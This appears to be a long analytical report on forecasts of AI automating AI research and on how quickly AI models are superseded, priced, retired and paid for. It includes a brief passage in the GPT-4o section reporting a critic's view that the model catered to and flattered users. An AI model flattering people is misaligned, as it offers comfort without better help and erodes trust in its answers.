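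The answer could still be yes, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 can begin as late as the start of 2027. It would be enough for the whole field to move at twice its 2018–2024 pace in 2027 and four times its 2018–2024 pace in 2028. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, but this doesn't settle the question. The estimate covers one company, and its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already faster than in earlier years.

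The result may not show which group forecasts better, because if progress doesn't triple, both will have given the right outcome a high probability (80% for the experts and 92% for the superforecasters). If it does triple, the experts will look clearly better, since they thought it 2.5 times as likely. The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume that the pace tripled or rose tenfold.

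Jack Clark also forecast to the end of 2028, giving about a 60% chance that an AI will by then be able to train a more powerful successor without people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, Help Net Security reports. That is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI will presumably judge for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did with the research intern, a goal it set in the fall of 2025 and declared met on time.

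Anthropic set the earliest deadline, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a definition of this as AI that is more skilled than the most capable people, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic recently rated Mythos 5.1 well below its own researchers, so the prediction will probably fail.

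In a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, 23 thought an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 called such automation a "severe and urgent" risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The 23 said only that an explosion could happen and gave no deadline, so no outcome would prove them wrong.

### Too fast in 2025, too slow in 2026

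Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research speed appeared earlier, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant a model by August that could complete, half of the time, programming tasks that take a person eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. Even Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached only 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

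Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. That was probably too low, since METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times for Anthropic, but it could still be about right because METR would not be surprised by 1.3. Greenblatt had already begun to change his mind in April, after several models in a row did better than he expected on large programming tasks that are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

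Ajeya Cotra's forecasts about software engineering went out of date even faster. She published them on January 14 with her other predictions for 2026, and a month later she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they already felt much too conservative.

Small differences in a growth rate can produce errors like these. Greenblatt put the historical doubling time for the length of task that models can complete at about 210 days, but he later estimated that it was roughly three and a half months in 2025. Task length grows 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and almost 11-fold at the faster one, so a forecaster who relied on the long-run trend would be off by a factor of three after a year.

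### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed forecast of AI taking over AI research is a story, *AI 2027*. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe how AI might automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their median dates were somewhat later. One method in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which supports the scenario, gave a median of 2028 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% range from 2025 to after 2050.

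Kokotajlo's group has since graded its own predictions and found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90% of the prediction. The group also concedes that it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down (AI Futures Project).

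Naam thinks the scenario is much further off. He looks at the length of tasks that AI completes without help 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. His figures come from the scenario, projections based on models' ECI scores, and what AI companies have published about their own work.

| Source of the estimate | Length of task completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, for July 2026 | about 11 hours |
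| Projection from GPT-6 Astra's ECI score | about 11 hours |
| Projection from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score | about 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, January to July 2026 | about 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's research tasks, with Naam's November adjustments | about 16 minutes |
| Google's internal tasks | about 9 minutes |

Eleven hours is 44 times as long as 15 minutes, but the two figures measure different things, as Naam acknowledges. The scenario uses the scale of METR's programming benchmark, which is based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes. A specialist might need only a tenth of that time, so an 11-hour benchmark task could take an OpenAI researcher 66 minutes, and the gap would shrink from 44-fold to about fourfold.

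Benchmark tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. In a real laboratory, a researcher may give an agent vague instructions or an impossible task, or the agent's tools may break. If 10% of tasks failed for such reasons, the agent would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's agents succeeded only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, so a few unavoidable failures could greatly shorten the measured task length. However, Naam tried to correct for such failures in November and still got only 16 minutes.

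The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. Claude Opus 4.5's task length was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so a table based on 50% would make the agents look far more capable.

Naam's better argument is that AI is improving more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or the benchmark trend implied. If real tasks were always ten times harder than benchmark tasks, AI would reach each milestone later but improve just as quickly. Yet the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October.

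Both trends matter, one for whether AI can help researchers and the other for whether it can replace them. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a 20-step project without a mistake about 1% of the time. It couldn't replace a researcher, but it could still save one a lot of work if its mistakes are easy to notice and fix.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. The scenario was behind reality on speed but far ahead of it on task length. This may be because people who supervise many unreliable agents can speed up research long before any agent can do it alone. The faster pace is therefore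 good evidence that AI is useful to researchers, but much weaker evidence that it is about to replace them.

### How quickly a benchmark can fall

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high on it to be told apart.

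Tier 4 fell far sooner than the five years some people expected it to last. Others expected AI to be running AI research by the time it fell, but it was not. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, and a few weeks after its release the model failed to match a training method that human researchers had already published.

The forecasters in METR's 2025 survey seem to have expected something like this. Both the experts and the superforecasters said that a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would hardly change their forecasts, because many of them already expected it by 2027. They considered month-long, open-ended projects a better test. If AI did better than people on those, the superforecasters' median chance of a tripled pace would rise from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. The closest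 experiment to this so far is Kirgis and colleagues' six-day study, in which experts rejected both papers.

Forecasters could also predict measures other than test scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. If AI agents replaced researchers, a company would spend less of its budget on salaries and more on computing. But the share could also rise because the company bought more chips for its human researchers' experiments, so forecasters would need to consider it alongside other measures.

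### How far to trust each side

There is little reason so far to trust either side's dates, which can change quickly. Kokotajlo has forecast when there will be an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that his median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August it was November 2027.

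Some of these changes had little to do with events. In December 2025, the group put its median date for full coding automation three to five years later than it had when AI 2027 came out, mostly because it had improved its model of how AI speeds up research (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025)). The medians also leave out how uncertain the forecasts are. In August, Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, but his 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

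Forecasters who expect rapid progress deserve more weight on tasks that a computer can check, because the cautious forecasts for 2026 soon looked too low. The skeptics have a better case about how much AI can do without help. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

In November 2026, forecasts shifted toward earlier dates. Lifland and his colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The largest single influence on the group was METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests and does not independently confirm the report. METR itself had doubts about the evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat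 under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

Even after 2027, it may be hard to say who was right. Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point where a company would choose to have only AI researchers over the world's best human researchers without AI. A company is unlikely to test directly whether it has reached that point, because it would have to dismiss its whole research staff.

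## How fast new models replace old ones

Nobody knows when AI companies could do without human researchers, but the companies publish a lot about how quickly their models replace one another. Some people think each new model makes the last one nearly worthless within months. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt an AI service now if a better and cheaper one is weeks or months away. Others expect older and smaller models to stay useful. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, Watkins (2026) compares AI models to cars, because last year's model is cheap and this year's is not. He advises firms to buy last year's abilities cheaply and use them widely.

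A model typically loses its lead within weeks, and a rival may match it at a much lower cost within months, but developers can usually keep using the older model for a year or more.

### How long a model stays the strongest

GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for almost a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. The lead has changed much more often since then. Epoch AI lists 13 record-holders between September 2024 and June 2026, so a new model took the lead about every 53 days. OpenAI's o1 led for the longest time, 104 days, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the shortest, 16 days. In seven of the 12 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

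Some of these changes made little practical difference. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by 0.8 points, but each score was uncertain by about three points either way. A gap of seven points, roughly what a developer gains by training with three times as much computation, takes longer to open. GPT-5 fell that far behind in March 2026, seven months after its release.

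In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They had come out eight days apart, and which is stronger depends on the job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra's pass rate on a set of legal assignments was more than double Fable's, but Fable did better when Epoch AI graded the two on its own staff's work.

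Small models also catch up with the best models from a few months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions. The cheapest, Luna, scored 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, which had held the record in February.

### How fast the price of an ability falls

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. They tracked how the lowest cost of reaching various scores changed over three years on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

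One of their examples is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could reach that score for about $300 per thousand questions. By July 2026, less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 40 cents per thousand.

This fall is unusually steep. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have dropped only to about three-quarters of a cent per question. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors offer it too. A developer therefore has the least time to recover its training costs when its model is most distinctive.

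Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes about a threefold fall to better algorithms. It also cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also estimated a 5- to 10-fold decline, and warned that it could slow because a model may need a minimum size to have some abilities.

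All these figures probably overstate how much cheaper real work has become. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* points out that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without improving them as much at real tasks, a problem Epoch AI acknowledges. Prices can also fall because a company sells at a loss. And a firm using AI often has to pay someone to check its output. If a job takes $10 of AI and $90 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI reduces the total from $100 to about $91.

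Comparisons of individual models show that a cheaper model can match or nearly match a new one within months. A month after Anthropic released Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of it on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Sol cost $1.04 per task and Fable cost $2.75, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the company's own 11-week-old GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

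### Why customers still pay for the newest model

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly, but the price of the newest abilities has not fallen in the same way. Watkins notes that OpenAI charged $60 to process a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, when it first sold access to GPT-3 in 2021. Three years later, customers could get the same performance for six cents. But when OpenAI released its first frontier reasoning model, it charged $60 again.

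Prices in 2026 show a similar pattern. In July, a million tokens of output from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, cost $30. GPT-6 Astra cost $50 in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 in November. The newer models can need fewer tokens for the same job, so these prices don't translate directly into the cost of a finished task.

Customers may spend more because they ask AI to do more. In Watkins's example, the price of a unit of AI work falls from $1 to 10 cents, but a job that used to take one unit now takes 50, so the bill rises from $1 to $5. An AI agent can use that much because it plans, uses other software, checks its work and tries again. Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 of its engineers adopted a coding agent.

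This spending is good evidence that older models don't satisfy everyone. If last year's abilities had been enough for all of a firm's work, it could have cut its bill to almost nothing. Some of the extra spending may be wasteful, though, since engineers who don't pay for their own tokens have little reason to choose a cheaper model.

### How long companies keep a model in service

Most developers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent schedule give the dates on which the companies stop accepting those requests. The website endoflife.date, which tracks how long companies support their products, lists release dates alongside the cutoff dates for OpenAI's models. The table uses these dates for six models that once led Epoch AI's index.

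| Model | Release | Days in the lead | Months from release to API shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 40 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 55 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 | 16 |

GPT-5 and o3 will shut down on December 11, 2026, and the last versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. GPT-5 will have been in service about eight times as long as it was the leading model.

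Anthropic's models from 2025 have mostly lasted 12 to 14 months. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and it currently promises not to retire its newest models until at least a year after release. It released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and will retire it on January 22, 2027. By September 2026, Anthropic had released five newer versions of Opus.

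OpenAI's models appear to be lasting less and less time, but the table exaggerates the trend because a model from 2025 can have a shutdown date by now only if its life was fairly short. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, has no shutdown date yet. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, so GPT-5.2 should last at least 18 months, longer than GPT-5. The policy is not a firm guarantee, since OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in October 2026.

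Experimental and specialized models can disappear much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025, less than five months after release. Chatbot users may also lose a model before developers do. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months before its API shutdown.

Retirement dates are a poor measure of how long a model stays useful, because a company may retire a model that people still want. Anthropic says it does so to free up computing capacity for new releases. OpenAI gave declining usage as a reason for one set of shutdowns in 2025, but usage may fall partly because the company recommends a replacement.

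### Smaller models and older models

Many tasks don't need the strongest model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still recommended the weaker Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge tasks. Xataka reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1 on much of this work and costs less than Opus 5.

A firm can work out whether a stronger model is worth its higher price. Suppose it has a million emails to sort. A small model sorts 98% of them correctly for $100, and the strongest model sorts 99% correctly for $2,000. The stronger model gets 10,000 more emails right for an extra $1,900, or 19 cents each. It is the better choice only if a misfiled email costs the firm more than 19 cents.

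Anthropic's recommendation is good evidence that cheaper models stay useful when a stronger one comes out, but it is little evidence about old models, because Opus 5.5 was only seven weeks old when Fable 5.2 came out. If a small new model is both cheaper and better than an old one, the firm sorting emails has no obvious reason to keep the old one.

Old models stay in use mainly because switching takes work. In *About the Deprecations category*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complains that small changes to a model can break many uses because carefully written instructions stop working. A new model may also reject requests that an old one accepted. For example, many programs set a "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, but recent Claude models return an error if a program changes it.

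Firms that have customized a model lose more when it is shut down. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. When OpenAI shuts down the original model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions, so the customer has to find another way to get the same behavior.

Whether it pays to switch depends a lot on how much a firm uses AI. Suppose a new model can do the same job for a thirteenth of the price, and adapting and testing the software costs $20,000 in staff time. A firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI would need almost 22 months to recover that cost, and by then the provider might have retired the new model too. A firm that spends $100,000 a month would recover it in about a week.

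Small customers therefore have good reason to stay with a model they have tested, even when it looks badly out of date. They can usually keep using it only until its developer shuts it down, though OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after ending public access. Firms that run their own copies of open-weight models don't face this deadline.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Some people prefer an old model for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying customers had asked for more time to move creative work to another model and said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. These users chose GPT-4o even though it was well behind on general ability, scoring 21 points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

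On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o for a second time, and it removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13. Four days later, developers lost access to a version tuned for chat. They lost the original version in October and will lose the remaining ones in January 2027. OpenAI now recommends replacing GPT-4o, once its flagship, with GPT-6 Luna, from its cheapest line of general-purpose models.

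VentureBeat describes one critic's view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences. A person can be strongly attached to a chatbot that flatters them without getting better help from it. But the users who had built creative work around GPT-4o also had a practical complaint, like that of a firm whose instructions stop working. The episode shows that some users value an older model, but not how many, since OpenAI attributed the requests only to a subset of its paying customers.

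### What happens to retired models

A company can stop running a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. Storing the weights should be cheap compared with running the models. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Answering requests quickly with the same model would require a group of expensive chips with enough fast memory to hold it.

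Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it was the first Anthropic model to go through a full retirement process, which includes a "retirement interview", a structured conversation meant to record the model's perspective on its own retirement. Anthropic says it took these measures partly for the possible welfare of its models, and also because retiring models can pose safety risks and have downsides for users and researchers.

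Once a company retires a model, other researchers can't repeat published experiments on it. Progress also becomes harder to measure, because they can't run new benchmarks on the old model. Preserving the weights helps only if the company gives people access. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again in some form, but has set no date.

### What a new model inherits

Much of what made an old model useful also passes to its successor. Developers sometimes continue training the same base model, so the successor starts with the old weights. Kaplan found that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss. We would expect this if they shared a base model, though it doesn't prove that they did.

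Developers who train a new model from scratch can still reuse data, including text they have already cleaned, people's ratings of earlier answers, and practice tasks with automatic tests. Some of this data loses its value as models improve. In reinforcement learning, a task that a model always completes correctly teaches it almost nothing, because every attempt earns the same reward. Developers therefore have to keep adding harder tasks.

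An old model can also produce training data for a new one. Distillation usually makes a student model that is no better than its teacher, but developers can train a better one if they have a way to check the teacher's answers. Suppose a model solves a type of math problem one time in ten. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, it will find at least one correct answer about 65% of the time. The developer can train the next model on the correct solutions, so that it solves these problems on its first attempt more often. The next model can also learn flaws this way, because a solution may reach the correct answer through bad reasoning.

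The methods used to build a model also outlast it. Denain and Wu estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Some of what the company learned from that work would still have been useful after it replaced that year's models. Even a failed experiment can be useful, because later teams can avoid repeating it.

Some methods need more upkeep than others. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the many adjustments engineers make to get the most out of a particular set of chips. A new model that runs on the same chips can benefit from these adjustments immediately, but engineers have to redo some of them when faster chips arrive.

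A model's exact behavior is much harder to reproduce in a new model than its abilities. Training a new model on an old one's answers can teach it to write in a similar style, but the two will still respond differently to many requests. A successor to GPT-4o can therefore have most of the same abilities and still disappoint people who liked GPT-4o's conversational style, or break software that a firm had tested only with GPT-4o.

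## What short model lifetimes do to AI businesses

An AI model loses value when a better or cheaper one appears, not because it wears out. Its developer has a limited time to earn back what it spent on the model.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $150 million a month after running costs. If a newer model replaces it after six months, it has earned $900 million, and the developer loses $100 million. If it lasts nine months, it earns $1.35 billion, and the developer gains $350 million. The model breaks even after about 6.7 months, so whether it recovers its cost can depend on when a rival releases a newer one.

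In practice, sales usually shrink rather than stop, because customers take time to switch. If the model's monthly earnings fall by 10% every month, they will eventually add up to $1.5 billion. If they fall by 20%, the total will never pass $750 million.

### What sets the rate of loss

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to explain how fast a model loses value. They treat the general ability of a company's models as an asset, like a factory, and assume its value depends on how the models compare with those of rivals.

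In their model, if all companies charge the same price, each company's market share is proportional to K^θ, where K is the ability of its AI model and θ measures how strongly customers respond to differences in ability. They set θ at 2.5. Four companies with equally good AI models would each have 25% of the market. If one of them made its AI model 10% better, its share would rise to about 30% and the others would each fall to about 23%, even though their AI models had not changed.

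The yearly rate at which a company's models lose value is

δ = δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × gap

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear and upkeep, set at 8%, and g is how fast the best available technology improves. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's ability to the company's own, and δ₂ is 0.6. δ₁ equals 1 + θ(1 − 1/N), where N is the number of competing companies. With four companies, δ₁ is about 2.9.

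If technology improves by 10% a year, a leading company that stops doing research loses value at a rate of about 37% a year. Zhang and Zhang give 23% for their simulation, but that figure doesn't follow from their settings. A company whose rival is 20% ahead loses another 11 percentage points. With only one company in the market, the rate would be 18%, so about half of the leader's loss comes from competition. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

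Ten percent a year seems very slow for AI. At 50% a year, the rate of loss would be about 152%, compounded continuously, so a model would lose 78% of its value in a year, compared with 31% at the slower pace.

Zhang and Zhang also simulate a market in which one of four companies raises its research effort by half. The other three keep improving their models at the usual pace, but the value of those models falls almost to zero, and the first company takes nearly the whole market within five years. The other three could have kept their share by spending about 1.7 times as much on research, but the simulation doesn't include a response. Real companies do respond, and the lead has changed every couple of months. The simulation is therefore more useful for explaining why developers have to keep improving their models than for predicting that one will win.

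### Three older results

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a better product than a newcomer would, because the new product replaces sales the monopolist already has. Suppose a company's old model earns $100 million a month and a better one would earn $130 million. Releasing the better one would add only $30 million a month. A newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $130 million, so it could afford to spend more on research.

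Arrow's result would apply to AI if one company had no close rivals. At present, a developer that holds back a new model will probably lose the old model's sales to a rival, so it gives up little by replacing its own product. This may be why OpenAI's new models so often replaced another OpenAI model at the top of Epoch AI's index.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed in 1992 how the prospect of being replaced discourages research. A company does research for the profits it will earn until the next innovation takes them away. The more research it expects others to do later, the less it gains from doing its own now. In a simple version of their model,

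value of an innovation = yearly profit / (interest rate + expected replacements per year)

A model that costs $1 billion to build and earns $150 million a month brings in $1.8 billion a year. If the interest rate is 10% and models are replaced every eight months on average, it is worth $1.125 billion, slightly more than it cost. If they are replaced every four months, it is worth only about $580 million, so nobody would build it.

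This describes the problem facing AI developers well, but they have spent more on research even as models have replaced each other faster. One reason is that the market has grown so quickly that a model can earn more in a shorter life. Developers also keep data and methods from each model, so the next release doesn't make all their earlier spending worthless. In Aghion and Howitt's basic model, newcomers do all the research, for the reason Arrow gave, but established companies build most of the leading AI models.

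Jeremy Bulow's 1986 theory of planned obsolescence fits most leading AI companies less well. A monopolist that sells durable goods has to compete with its own used goods. For example, a textbook publisher sells fewer new copies when students can buy old ones, so it has a reason to bring out new editions more often than the subject requires. A company that rents out its goods doesn't have this reason, because it still owns the old ones and sets their price. Most leading AI companies in effect rent out their models, so they probably retire old ones more because chips are scarce than to make customers upgrade. Bulow's theory applies more to developers of open-weight models, whose old models remain available for free and compete with their new ones.

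### How each model can pay while its developer loses money

In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei used round numbers to explain how an AI company could lose more money every year even though each of its models was profitable. In his example, each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its cost in the following year. The table adds a fourth year, in which the company stops increasing its spending.

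| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The company loses money whenever the next model costs more than the current one earns. Here each model earns twice what it cost, but the next costs ten times as much, so the losses grow until the company stops expanding.

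The LessWrong essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* makes a similar argument about computing power. If a company keeps half of its revenue after paying to run its models, the income from using half of its chips to serve customers will pay for using the other half on research. But suppose it will need three times as many chips next year, half of them to serve customers. If it wants to use that many for research now, it would need one and a half times its present total for research alone.

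Dubach objects in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's argument depends on keeping a lead that customers will pay for. The $10 billion model may never return double its cost if an open-weight model catches up with it after six months. If the $20 billion would have come in evenly over the year and sales stopped after six months, the developer would only break even.

### What the accounts show

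GPT-5 may not have earned back its cost during its four months as OpenAI's main model. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue in that period after paying for computing. After salaries, marketing and other operating costs, it barely broke even, and it probably made a loss after paying Microsoft its share of revenue. These figures exclude research spending. GPT-5's gross profit over the four months was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before its release.

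That test is strict, because GPT-5 kept earning money from developers after newer models came out, and some of the earlier research also contributed to those models. Older models can be an important source of profit. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI's overall margin rose because customers shifted toward cheaper older models and business contracts, not because its frontier models became more profitable to run.

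OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue, $34 billion of costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Those totals can't show whether Amodei is right, because a company would report a large loss whether it had profitable models and fast-growing research spending or models that never earned back their costs.

Anthropic has provided better evidence. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue and an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. The company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure that year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, covers later events.

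In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.29 billion of revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware). After also paying for marketing and its partners' fees, it kept 66% of its revenue, or about $10.8 billion, which is more than it spent on computing for all purposes in 2025. The comparison leaves out researchers' pay and development work in 2026, but it suggests that Anthropic's models were earning back their cost quickly.

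Anthropic as a whole was close to breaking even. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but that is a poor measure of how its models performed financially, because most of it came from debt that converts into shares. The value of this debt rose with Anthropic's valuation, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

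### How quickly Anthropic's models lose their sales

OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* notes Anthropic's disclosure that model versions released between April and September brought in more than 80% of its revenue from July to September. Much of this shift toward newer models came from growth in total sales. Models released before April earned all of the first quarter's $4.7 billion in revenue, but less than a fifth of the third quarter's $16.96 billion, or at most $3.4 billion. Their sales therefore fell by at least 28% in six months, while total sales more than tripled.

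Data from Ramp, which provides corporate credit cards, also show several generations of models selling at once. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 made up 28% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. The older Sonnet 4.6 made up 8.3%, slightly more than the much stronger and more expensive Fable 5. Opus 5 made up 3.5%, even though Anthropic released it only on July 24.

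OnlyCFO uses the 80% figure to question Anthropic's high gross margin. Accountants treat the cost of developing a model as research, separate from the cost of serving customers. This makes sense for ordinary software, which a company can sell for years. But if a company has to replace its models every few months to keep its customers, some of its research is closer to a running cost. When OnlyCFO counts half of Anthropic's research that way, the gross margin for the first half of 2026 falls from about 85% to 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary, and even the lower margin would be respectable for many businesses.

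Anthropic's sales also seem to depend on how its models compare with those of rivals. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter but rose only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a weak period for its models, when users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. This would fit Zhang and Zhang's model. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, and the company says it has had too few chips to meet demand. One quarter's sales are not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

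Some of the revenue may shorten the models' lives, because it comes from customers who are building competing products. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from companies breaking its rules. OnlyCFO says these companies were mainly using Claude's answers to train their own models.

### Long contracts for short-lived products

Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. Some of the contracts last far longer than any model. A $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). But many of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending at any time, and five of them provide about a quarter of its revenue.

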